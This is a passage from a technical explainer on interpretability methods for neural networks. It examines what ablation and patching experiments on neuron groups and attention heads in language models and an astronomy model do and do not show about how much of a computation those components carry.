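As in the number-comparison experiments, the number of changed answers does not measure what share of the computation a neuron group carries. An answer flips when the margin falls by more than its original value, which has no fixed relation to the size of the whole computation. Suppose the margin is +4 on the two-step question and −8 on the single-step question. Replacing the entire computation with that of the single-step question would move the margin by 12. A group of neurons that moves it by 6 covers only half that distance but still flips the answer. Its Δ / m₀ is 1.5, close to the median for Qwen3-1.7B.

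Switching the entire computation also changes what attention heads bring to the last token, so even that half would not be a share of one component's effect. Calculating the explained share of the MLPs' effect would require measuring the effect of patching all their neurons at that token.

A large effect can also fail to flip an answer that starts with a wide margin. The full group failed to flip four of the 32 answers, all of which had original margins of at least 4.6 logits. Those groups may have carried less of the computation, or the model may have started further from the threshold.

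### Separate subsets that each flip the answer

Few of the flips needed all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. These are the best subsets from an exhaustive search, and a typical subset of the same size has less effect. At size four, the search had to find only one subset out of 495 that flipped the answer.

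Yavuz then looked for minimal flipping subsets, which flip the answer but contain no smaller subset that does, and checked whether any two had no neurons in common. He found such a pair for 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped. For each of these questions, two researchers who had each found only one subset of the pair could have presented entirely different neurons as the group that controls the answer.

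Whether such pairs exist depends heavily on the original margin. Suppose 12 neurons each lower the margin by 0.5 logits when removed, and their effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer (four would produce a tie), so the group contains two separate sets of five that can each flip it. If the margin is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The same neurons, with the same effects, therefore look much more like a single unit at the larger margin.

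Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among the flipped questions, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 logits had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He treats the comparison as exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the questions with large margins may differ in other ways. It is still a reason to consider margins when comparing uniqueness between models. Qwen3-1.7B had the fewest questions with disjoint subsets, but it also had the largest margins on the seven questions that all three models answered.

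Margins alone cannot explain all the pairs. If two disjoint subsets each lower the margin by more than m₀, their separate effects sum to more than 2m₀. In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the median effect of the full group was below 2m₀, so the effect can have exceeded 2m₀ on at most five questions in each model. Seven questions in each had disjoint flipping subsets. So for at least two questions in each model, patching the whole group had less effect than the sum of the separate effects of two of its parts. Either the parts' effects overlap or the remaining neurons counteract them.

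The original answer, "Scar", needs both subsets, at least in the sense that corrupting either one more than eliminates its margin. The subsets are therefore not redundant like the two inputs of an OR gate. If either could produce "Scar" without the other, corrupting just one would leave the answer in place. They behave like the two inputs in the earlier product example.

So each subset is sufficient to produce "Simba" and neither is necessary, while both matter for producing "Scar". Testing whether one subset alone could support "Scar" would require ablating the other neurons.

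The count of 17 may be too high, because Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check what text the model would write. He did check four subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, and all four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons, so they were not disjoint. The count may also be too low, because the search covered only 12 neurons per question. A group with no disjoint alternatives among those 12 might have many elsewhere in the model.

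Different sets of components can also produce the same behaviour in other tasks. Eswar and colleagues installed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of matrix rows that barely overlapped. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour in small networks trained on toy tasks, and Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. One of the circuits Chen and colleagues found was extremely sparse, yet none of its connections was indispensable.

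### Effects that nearly add up

Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets, so he could test directly whether the neurons' effects add up. He predicted each subset's effect by summing its neurons' individual effects and multiplying by a constant slope, which was 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.80 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.83 for Gemma-3-1B. The fit explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. A subset's effect was therefore about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, but that sum still predicted well which subsets had larger effects.

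Yavuz found a clear interaction in only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models, counting a pair if its joint effect differed from the sum of the two single effects by more than a threshold. The threshold was at least three times the numerical noise. That noise reached 0.5 logits in some cases, where an interaction of more than a logit could go uncounted.

As with the 1,000 neurons in the earlier example, interactions too small to detect could still add up. If the single effects in a group summed to 7.5 logits and the joint effect was 6, the 1.5-logit difference spread evenly over the 66 pairs would be only 0.023 logits per pair. The selection also favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so the groups may leave out neurons that matter only in combination.

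### From one question to another

The groups' effects were consistent when Yavuz reworded a question. Across all subsets, the rank correlation between effects on the original wording and on other wordings was 0.97 or 0.98 in each model. A rank correlation compares the order of the subsets, not the size of their effects, but such high values make it unlikely that the best small subsets did well only because of one prompt's wording.

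The same neurons had little effect on other questions. Yavuz kept each group fixed and applied it to a different two-step question, copying activations from that question's own first step. The median effect was 18% of the margin in Qwen3-1.7B, 9% in Llama-3.2-1B and 11% in Gemma-3-1B, compared with 152–189% on the questions he had used to select the groups. On the seven questions that all three models answered, the effect was at most 3%.

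A group that performed the second step of two-step reasoning in general should have affected many questions. These groups had limited transfer, so they are more specific. They might hold particular facts or promote particular output words, and the limited transfer is consistent with both. Yavuz chose each group for its effect on a single question, which may partly explain this result. A search for neurons that matter across many questions might find a different set.

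Testing for specificity is still useful because comparing a group with random neurons can't show whether the group is specific to a question. In Yavuz's separate experiment on questions about capitals, a group outperformed random neurons and transferred to new questions, but showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question.

### A small circuit and what remains without it

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept a subset of neurons and removed everything else to test whether the subset could produce an answer. Patching a subset tests whether it can change one. They used a five-layer model that they had trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model sets the activations of all but the eight most active to zero. This forces neurons to specialise. Given a description of a neuron, another language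 model could tell texts that activated it from texts that did not with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model of equal loss.

Given one prompt, "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, then built a circuit by beam search, which extends several promising sets of neurons in parallel. They scored the circuit by faithfulness and completeness, each defined as the probability of "eat" after zeroing the relevant neurons, divided by its probability in the intact model. They did not subtract the score of a fully ablated model, and they zeroed only MLP neurons.

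A circuit of eleven neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. On its own, the circuit gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93. Without it, the other neurons still give "eat" a probability of about 0.20, so the circuit is sufficient by the study's standard but not fully necessary.

The circuit looks more complete on a probability scale than it would on a logit scale. The drop in probability from 0.98 to 0.93 lowers the odds of "eat" from 49:1 to about 13:1, so the other neurons make the model considerably more confident, although the faithfulness score barely reflects this. Removing the circuit lowers the odds much further, to about 1:4, so the 11 neurons matter most.

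Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median size of 12. These circuits are a tiny share of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons, but most of those neurons are inactive on any one prompt. If each word in the sentence about Jack is one token, at most 400 neurons can be active across its ten words and five layers, and eleven neurons are almost 3% of that maximum.

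Each of these circuits also explains a single prediction, whereas the circuits for subject-verb agreement had to work on many sentences. Their small size depends on the architecture too. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined roughly 150 sparse neurons. A search in the dense MLP could therefore return a different number of neurons for the same prediction.

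## Large ablation effects that say little about the task

Ablating a few neurons can have a large effect on a model's performance on a task even if those neurons carry no information about it. The model may depend on some activations in the same way regardless of the question, and a researcher who looks only at the drop in performance could mistake that general support for the mechanism that performs the task.

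### Twelve neurons and ten capitals

Yavuz found such a case in Qwen3-0.6B. He asked the model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one. He selected 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21 much as he did for the two-step questions, but he based the choice on the effect of zeroing neurons at the last token instead of patching them.

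Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by a median of 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive: across all 4,096 subsets, the sum of the single effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair of neurons had a clear interaction. The same neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest single effect on every original question, and again on every new question when Yavuz repeated the selection. No subset removed half of the margin, so the ablations didn't change any answers.

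These results are weak evidence for a small mechanism that recalls capitals, because the margin barely changed when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from other capital questions. The median change was zero when the other question had the same correct letter and only the countries and cities differed, and a 1% rise when the correct letter differed too. Replacing the activations with their averages over other capital questions also had no effect.

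The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their median size was 2.53, while a neuron's activation typically differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Copying a value from another question therefore changes a neuron's activation by about 5%, whereas zeroing changes it by 100%.

### How a constant can be necessary

A simple formula shows how a model can need a signal that carries no information about the question. Treat the 12 neurons as one neuron with activation h, and let s be the evidence for the right letter that the rest of the model supplies:

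margin = s · (0.73 + 0.27 · h / 2.53)

If s is 4, the margin is 4 when h is at its usual activation of 2.53. Setting h to zero lowers the margin by 27%, to 2.92, but setting h to 2.41, a typical value from another question, lowers it only to 3.95. The model needs h for its full confidence, but s alone determines which answer wins. A variable that never changes has zero mutual information with the question, and h is practically the same for Paris and Stockholm, so later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

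A constant could also work by addition, for example by always favouring the letter A. Removing it would lower the margin when A is right and raise it when B is right. But neuron 692 still had the largest effect on all ten questions after Yavuz swapped the options, which fits a multiplier better than a fixed preference for one letter.

Selecting neurons by the effect of zeroing them made this outcome more likely, because a neuron with a large constant activation can score highly. For a typical neuron in this group, attribution patching between two capital questions would have multiplied the gradient by about 0.12 instead of 2.53, making the score roughly 21 times smaller.

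Other researchers have found near-constant signals in the residual stream, where a few coordinates take extremely large values at certain tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these values vary little relative to their averages. It tested replacing them with zero and with their averages, and concluded that they act as "fixed but important biases", or constants the model adds regardless of input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested whether this is always true by replacing values in some collections of text with averages from another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reported that tokens with massive activations keep highly consistent patterns across layers, even for diverse inputs, and that relaxing this consistency improved performance on several tasks. A model can therefore depend on a nearly constant signal that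 isn't the best one for it.

### Three neurons and the word "Paris"

A more dramatic example comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, who looked for "critical neurons" whose removal makes a whole model fail. They took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times and scored each unit by

importance = average of |activation on the clean text − activation on the noisy text|

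They then zeroed units in order of importance, one more at a time, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

The score measures how far a unit's activation moves, not how much the output depends on that unit. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate, which is probably much larger than the embeddings. A unit that is nearly constant on ordinary text could therefore score highly if the noise disrupts it.

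Qin and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than usual. Their figures work out to about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layout, has 458,752 MLP neurons in the usual sense. Most of the critical units belong to the output projection, so they may be coordinates of an MLP layer's output.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search stopped after three units. Qin and colleagues asked the model for the capital of France and zeroed the units cumulatively.

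| Units zeroed | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.738 | 1 |
| First two | 0.457 | 1 |
| All three | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

Zeroing the second unit divided the odds of "Paris" by about 3.3, and zeroing the third divided them by about 170,000. Someone who tested only this question might conclude that the three units store the fact, or at least are essential to recalling it.

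The damage was much broader than that. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.86 to about 22,000, and its answers to simple questions became strings of backslashes. Qin and colleagues zeroed the critical units in three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, including this one, and all three then scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

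The seven zeros are nearly the same result repeated. On the science benchmark, guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a zero means the model no longer produced usable answers. The programming test checked whether the response contained code, and one of the mathematics tests checked for signs of structured reasoning. A model that writes only backslashes fails all of these tests, even if the relevant knowledge remains in some form.

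The critical units interacted strongly, unlike the 12 neurons for capital questions. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four they found in Llama-3.2-1B. When their perplexities are converted to losses, the increases from zeroing each unit alone add up to 0.09. Zeroing any three together raised the loss by at most 0.33, but zeroing all four raised it by 11.4. Neurons that provide general support can therefore have additive or highly redundant effects, and neither pattern shows whether they carry task content.

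Qin and colleagues found critical sets of 3 to 45 units in 21 models. In the models they tested for this, texts in five languages identified the same units, and base and fine-tuned versions failed in similar ways. They conclude that the units "control core language processing functions rather than task-specific components", and suggest that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which some can compensate for others. The experiments support the claim that the models depend broadly on these units, but "control" is a stronger claim, because a model can depend on a fixed signal that has no influence on which words it outputs. The severity also varied. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 units raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, and zeroing even 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold on the test passage.

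Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of Llama-3.3-70B's seven critical units by various factors instead of removing them, and the experiment hints at how the model depends on these units.

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Halving the activations did little harm, and reversing their sign did far less harm than setting them to zero. This suggests that the model mainly needs values of roughly the usual size, and that their exact values are unlikely to carry detailed information about the text. But rescaling keeps any differences between texts in proportion, so a more direct test would be to replace each activation with its average or with its value from another passage.

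If the critical units help produce massive activations, either replacement should do little damage. Qin and colleagues found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, and they argue from this that the units are not merely outliers in scale. The result makes rounding errors an unlikely cause, but the units could still have unusually large activations.

### What each replacement tests

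An ablation's effect depends on what the replacement value preserves. The table compares four replacements, using the 12 neurons from the capital questions.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Change in the margin | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the model need an activation of about this size? | −27% | None |
| Average over similar questions | Does it need the variation between those questions? | 0% | Runs on a reference set |
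| Value from another question (resampling) | Does it need the value to match this question? | 0% to +1% | Comparable prompts and repeated draws |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | How well can it do with any one fixed value? | Not measured, probably near 0% | Fitting a constant for each candidate set |

The estimate for optimal ablation follows from the result for the average, since the average is one of the constants the fitting procedure could choose. Li and Janson prove a more general version. Let g(a) be the expected loss when a component is fixed at the value a. If an ablation chooses replacement values independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over those values. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so no such ablation does less damage than the best constant. Any loss that zeroing or resampling adds beyond that minimum therefore comes from passing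 misleading values to later layers.

Optimal ablation takes a lot of computation because Li and Janson fit the constant by gradient descent, starting from the average, and the best value changes with the set being ablated. A search through many candidate sets would need a new fit for each one. For some tasks, a matched prompt that changes only the relevant information, such as the names in an indirect-object sentence, takes less computation. On the indirect-object task, the ranking of components from optimal ablation was closest to the ranking from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeroing. But someone has to design the matched prompts for each task, and some behaviours may have no suitable pairs.

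Resampling between questions of the same kind is the most direct test of whether neurons carry question-specific content. A comparison with random neurons takes only one more run per prompt and draw but, as noted earlier, can't show this. Resampling can have a large effect. Yavuz used zeroing to select a group of neurons for two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing their values with those from another question lowered the margin by 137%, about as much as zeroing them did (131%). Some of that drop could come from misleading values, so a large resampling effect is weaker evidence of question-specific content than it may appear.

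Measuring how widely the model depends on the neurons takes a separate test, in which they are zeroed on unrelated benchmarks like the seven that Qin and colleagues used. Yavuz tested his 12 neurons only on questions about capitals, so they could support language use in general or something narrower, such as choosing between two lettered options.

### What a resampling null leaves open

Resampling preserves everything that the tested questions have in common. All of Yavuz's questions asked about capitals, offered two options and followed three worked examples. A neuron that detected questions about capitals would have nearly the same activation on all of them, so swapping its values between questions would barely change them and would preserve the information that distinguishes these questions from other text. Averages have the same limitation. So do optimal constants, because the fitting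 procedure can choose a value that keeps this shared information.

To look for information that the prompts share, a researcher could take replacement values from questions that change one of their common features. Two-option questions about currencies would keep the format but change the subject, while questions about capitals without options would do the reverse. If only values from the currency questions lowered the margin, the neurons would probably carry information about capitals as a subject. But the less the prompts resemble each other, the more spoofing is likely to contribute to the drop.

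The null result also applies only to the variation that occurred among the tested questions. If the effect of the 12 neurons is proportional to their activation, changing all 12 activations by 5% in the same direction would move the margin by about 1.4%. Changes in different directions would partly cancel, and the remaining effect would be too small to distinguish reliably from zero in this experiment. Recording the activations, which takes one forward pass per question, would have been enough to predict the result.

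When activations do vary between questions, a null result can also come from redundancy. Yavuz also intervened only at the last token, so the same neurons could still carry information about a particular country or city earlier in the prompt.

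## Specific effects that leave most of the behaviour standing

The 12 neurons for capital questions mattered to the model but carried no detectable information about the question. Researchers also find units with the opposite profile. Ablating them impairs the chosen behaviour and little else, but leaves most of that behaviour intact. Such an effect has high specificity, meaning the units matter more to this behaviour than to others, but low coverage, meaning they account for little of the behaviour.

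### Neurons for four kinds of task

Neuroscientists have linked language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people to different networks in the human brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models divide these abilities among neurons in a similar way. It uses 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers. In one physical reasoning pair, a rubber duck dropped into water floats and an iron chain sinks.

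For each task, they scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1%, counting only neurons with positive scores. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the six models they tested, has 64 layers of 27,648 MLP neurons each, or 1,769,472 in all, so each set contains about 1,769. They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task.

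The table gives the drops in accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in percentage points. "Zeroed" means that the neurons' activations were set to zero, and "patched" means that they were replaced with those from the other prompt in the pair. The baseline accuracies are averages over all six models. For these baselines, a pair is correct only if the model prefers the right answer to both prompts, so guessing would give 25%.

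| Domain of the ablated neurons | Baseline accuracy | Zeroed: same domain | Zeroed: other domains | Patched: same domain | Patched: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | 8.5 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 85% | 6.2 | 0.7 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Physical | 81% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Social | 83% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Mean ablation gave a similar pattern, with drops of 1.8 to 8.0 points in the same domain and 0.6 in the others.

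Han and colleagues conclude from the ablations and from how many neurons the tasks share that the models have a modular organisation like the brain's. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the neurons common to two tasks made up 12.4% of all those selected for either task when the tasks were in the same domain, and 2.6% when they were in different domains. With 1,769 neurons selected per task, that is roughly 390 shared neurons within a domain and 90 across domains, compared with about 2 expected by chance. An algorithm that grouped the tasks only by their shared neurons came close to reproducing the four domains, with an average score of 0.78 across the six models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

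The brain may specialise partly to save energy, but a transformer doesn't save energy by using fewer neurons. Han and colleagues therefore argue that the demands of the tasks alone can produce modularity, perhaps because separate neurons keep simultaneous computations from interfering.

They also checked whether the groups merely reflect similar wording. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts gave a score of at most 0.39. In GPT-2 small, the shared neurons separated only language from everything else, and language was the only domain in which the model performed above chance. The GPT-2 control is weaker than it seems, because the model mostly gave the same answer to both prompts of a reasoning pair, so there was little task-specific processing for the attribution scores to detect.

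Neither control rules out that many of the neurons promote a type of answer. For example, many of the formal tasks end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Giving tasks from different domains the same answer format would test this.

### Why the domain neurons' effects are small

The ablations are good evidence of specificity. Neurons for other domains are a stricter control than random neurons, because they also score highly on some task. General damage therefore can't explain why zeroing language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on other tasks. The evidence is much weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 1.5 and 0.6 points.

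If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct starts near the six-model average, its accuracy is still about 75% on language tasks after zeroing the language neurons, and above 80% on social tasks after zeroing the social neurons. Accuracy stays this high partly because the neurons were zeroed rather than patched. Patching lowered accuracy on formal tasks by 32.9 points and zeroing by only 6.2, because patching inserts evidence for a wrong answer, while zeroing mainly removes evidence for the right one. Accuracy also stays the same when zeroing weakens the right answer without changing which answer scores highest.

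The design of the test may matter more. Han and colleagues never ablated a task's own neurons while the model performed that task, because they thought this "would trivially show an effect". Two tasks in the same domain share only about 22% of their selected neurons, so even if a task depended entirely on its own top 0.1%, ablating another task's neurons would leave more than three-quarters of that set in place. The drops therefore measure how much one task's neurons matter to other tasks in the same domain, and could greatly understate how much they matter to their own task.

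The selection may also have missed relevant neurons. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, so a neuron that acts only at an earlier word gets no score. In the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, 10 of the 18 neurons acted at the subject, several words before the verb.

Ablating more neurons increased coverage but reduced specificity. The next table shows the average drops across the four domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using patching.

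| Neurons ablated | Drop in same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 885 (0.05%) | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,769 (0.1%) | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 17,695 (1%) | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 88,474 (5%) | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablating a hundred times as many neurons almost tripled the drop in the same domain and made the drop in other domains about 14 times as large. This is consistent with a small specialised group followed by many weaker neurons that several domains share. Han and colleagues illustrate the separation with a question about rubber bands. After they zeroed the physical neurons, the model drew wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences, and after they zeroed the language neurons, it made grammatical errors but got the physics right. They tested only one question this way, and they zeroed the top 5% of neurons, where the separation is weakest on average.

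The headline result for all six models, an average drop of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them, also depends on the weighting. The average weights every pair of tasks equally, and about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, where the effects are largest. Weighting the four domains equally gives a within-domain drop of 19.1 points.

A researcher could measure coverage by ablating each task's own top neurons on new examples of that task and calculating the share of all the MLP neurons' total effect on the logits that they explain. A large share would mean the drops were small because the neurons came from other tasks. If the share were small, a joint search for neurons could help distinguish poor selection from many small contributions.

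### A curve that flattens after five heads

A set's effect can also stop growing as the set gets larger. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found this with attention heads in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among labelled options. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about which requests belong there. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from that marker.

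The model should choose an option by its description. To test whether it does, Khan and colleagues moved every name to the next option's description. They then measured how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description, which they called the shortcut rate. For their fine-tuned version of Laya, the rate was 75.0% on the two held-out sets of options.

Khan and colleagues mean-ablated each of the model's 448 heads separately on questions from two other sets of options. For each head, they measured the fall in the name gap, which is the score of the option with the right name minus that of the option with the right description. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for 29% of the summed positive effects, and the top twenty for 44%. Before the experiment, they had predicted that the top ten would account for at least half and that ablating them would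 lower the shortcut rate by at least 20 points, but the rate fell by 8.1 points.

| Heads ablated | Shortcut rate, top heads | Shortcut rate, random heads | Accuracy with original names, top heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | – | 90.3% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 72.6% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% |

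The shortcut rate is flat from 5 to 20 ablated heads, with differences that fall within the margin of error of about 7 points. It then falls steeply, but so does accuracy on ordinary questions, where name and description agree. With 80 heads ablated, the shortcut rate is close to the 27% expected from random guessing, so the low rate there is poor evidence that those heads read names.

Khan and colleagues got a far larger effect by stopping every marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, in all heads at once. The held-out shortcut rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Ablating the top ten heads produced about 15% of that fall, and ablating the top twenty about 18%. These shares are rough, because blocking one kind of attention differs from replacing a head's whole output.

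### Distributed, redundant or badly selected

Khan and colleagues describe the reading of names as both distributed and redundant. Each further ablation should remove a little more of a distributed signal, whereas ablations should have little effect on a redundant one until few copies remain. The flat stretch followed by a steep fall looks more like redundancy, but the general damage at 40 heads could also have caused the fall.

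Simple redundancy doesn't explain the single-head effects. If any head could replace another, ablating one would do almost nothing, but ablating the strongest head lowered the name gap by 3.8 logits, about half of the average gap of 7.5. The top ten effects sum to 23.5 logits, so if they were additive, ablating all ten heads would have reversed the average gap and cut the shortcut rate much further. Several of the heads may handle the same signal in sequence, as in the indirect-object circuit, in which case the sum counts that signal more than once. The ranking may also hold poorly across option sets, because Khan and colleagues measured the single effects on one group of option sets and the joint effect on another. Measuring the name gap on the original questions after ablating all ten heads would distinguish these explanations. Under either one, the 29% is the ten heads' share of the summed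 single-head effects and doesn't measure how much they explain together.

The ranking may also have selected the wrong heads. Sixteen of the top twenty direct less than 3% of a marker's attention to the option's own name, although 21 heads in the model direct more than 30% there. Some of the high-ranking heads may prepare information that other heads read, or affect the choice in another way. Across all 448 heads, attention to the name was uncorrelated with the effect of ablation.

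The reading is also more concentrated by layer than by head. Blocking attention to the names in layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points on the full sample of 320 questions, about four-fifths of the effect of blocking it in layers 14 to 17. The most informative next step would be to block this attention in layer 16 for one head, then for larger and larger groups of heads. If a few heads produced most of the fall, the original selection was poor. If the rate fell steadily as more heads were blocked, that would suggest the reading is spread across heads. If it stayed high until nearly every head was blocked, that would suggest redundancy.

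The existing controls exclude some explanations. Replacing the ten heads' outputs with zero instead of their averages gave a similar shortcut rate, 65.0%, so the use of averages doesn't explain the small effect. Preventing description tokens from attending to names had almost no effect, so information about the names doesn't reach the markers mainly through the descriptions.

### An influential head and a head that others can replace

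Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found clearer evidence of redundancy. They studied how the model AION-1 helps predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that astronomers use to estimate distance. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.869 when the model received only the galaxy's total brightness at several wavelengths, and 0.931 when it also received an image.

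Head 1 in the first of the model's 12 layers looked important because its output predicted a galaxy's spatial extent better than any other head's output in that layer did. Zeroing it changed R² by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies tested. The model does use spatial extent, since R² fell to 0.556 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with compact blobs of the same brightness. But the other 11 heads in the layer together predicted spatial extent as well as Head 1 did, so the information was still available without it.

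Head 3 in the same block showed the opposite pattern. Its output predicted the tested physical properties about as well as the other heads' outputs did, with a slight lead on dust, but zeroing it lowered R² by 0.052, most of the 0.062 gained from adding images. Zeroing the next most influential head in the block lowered R² by 0.003. Among the fifth of galaxies whose light was most dimmed by dust, zeroing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.108. The later heads that seemed likely to carry this large effect explained very little of it.

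### Freezing four later heads

Zhang and colleagues looked for those later heads in four steps.

1. They estimated the effect of zeroing each of the model's 144 heads, using activation × gradient. In the first block, these estimates ranked the heads almost exactly as real ablations did. Among the dustiest galaxies, five heads in later blocks had estimated effects above a threshold of 0.0083.
2. They zeroed each of the five heads. Four had measured effects above the threshold, two in block 2 and two in block 5. Zhang and colleagues call these heads "confirmed", which means only that they affect the prediction, not that they carry Head 3's signal.
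3. They removed Head 3's output from the input of one later head at a time, leaving every other head's input unchanged. The outputs of the four confirmed heads changed by 79–105% of their original size, so these heads do depend strongly on Head 3. But cutting any one connection reproduced at most 7.1% of Head 3's effect on R², compared with at most 0.2% for control heads.
4. They zeroed Head 3 while freezing all four heads at their original outputs. They then calculated the mediated fraction, the part of Head 3's effect that freezing removed.

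Among the dustiest galaxies, the mediated fraction was 0.030 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.064). Zeroing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.108 normally and by about 0.105 with the four heads frozen. Freezing four control heads from the same blocks instead raised the drop to about 0.112, a mediated fraction of −0.041. The control heads' normal responses therefore slightly reduced the damage, which is a small case of self-repair.

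In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), freezing the attention patterns of selected heads removed a substantial part of an upstream change's effect. Since freezing tests can detect substantial mediation, the AION-1 result makes these four heads unlikely to be the main route.

The mediated fraction is stronger evidence than the single-connection test because R² depends on squared errors. Suppose zeroing Head 3 shifts each prediction by an amount unrelated to the model's original error, and one route carries a quarter of every shift. Cutting only that route would cause (1/4)², or 6%, of the loss in R². Freezing that route while zeroing Head 3 would remove 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, of the loss. A result of 7% from cutting one connection is compatible with a route that carries a quarter of the signal, but a mediated fraction of 3% is hard to reconcile with such a route.

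Squaring may also explain an apparent interaction within Head 3. Among the dustiest galaxies, zeroing the head's output at only the 112 central image tokens had 3.0% of the effect of zeroing it at all the image tokens, and zeroing it at only the other 464 had 41.9%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the effect depends on many tokens jointly. But under the same assumptions as before, these figures correspond to 17% and 65% of the shift in the predictions, or 82% together, so most of the original shortfall from 100% could come from squaring.

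### The routes that remain

Zhang and colleagues leave open three routes for head 3's signal. It could pass through the MLPs, through many later heads that each carry a small part of it, or directly to the part of the system that predicts redshift via the kind of residual-stream bypass that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe.

Head 3's effect was much larger than that of any later head Zhang and colleagues ablated, the largest of which lowered R² by only 0.005 over all galaxies. Replacing Head 3's output with its average lowered R² by 0.099, even more than replacing it with zero, so the use of zero is unlikely to explain the effect.

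Freezing more components could distinguish between the routes not yet ruled out. A researcher could zero Head 3 while freezing all 132 heads in the later blocks, then repeat the test with all 12 MLPs frozen instead, and then with both groups frozen. Any loss that remained in the last test would come from the direct route. If freezing all the later heads removed much of the loss, many weak connections would probably explain it. If only freezing the MLPs did so, researchers should search the MLP neurons next.

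Cutting the connections from Head 3 to all four confirmed heads at once would also help. This would disturb those heads' outputs in an otherwise normal run, whereas freezing restores them in a run that removing Head 3 has already disturbed. As in the indirect-object circuit, the two tests could disagree, for example if the four heads matter mainly when the other routes are intact.
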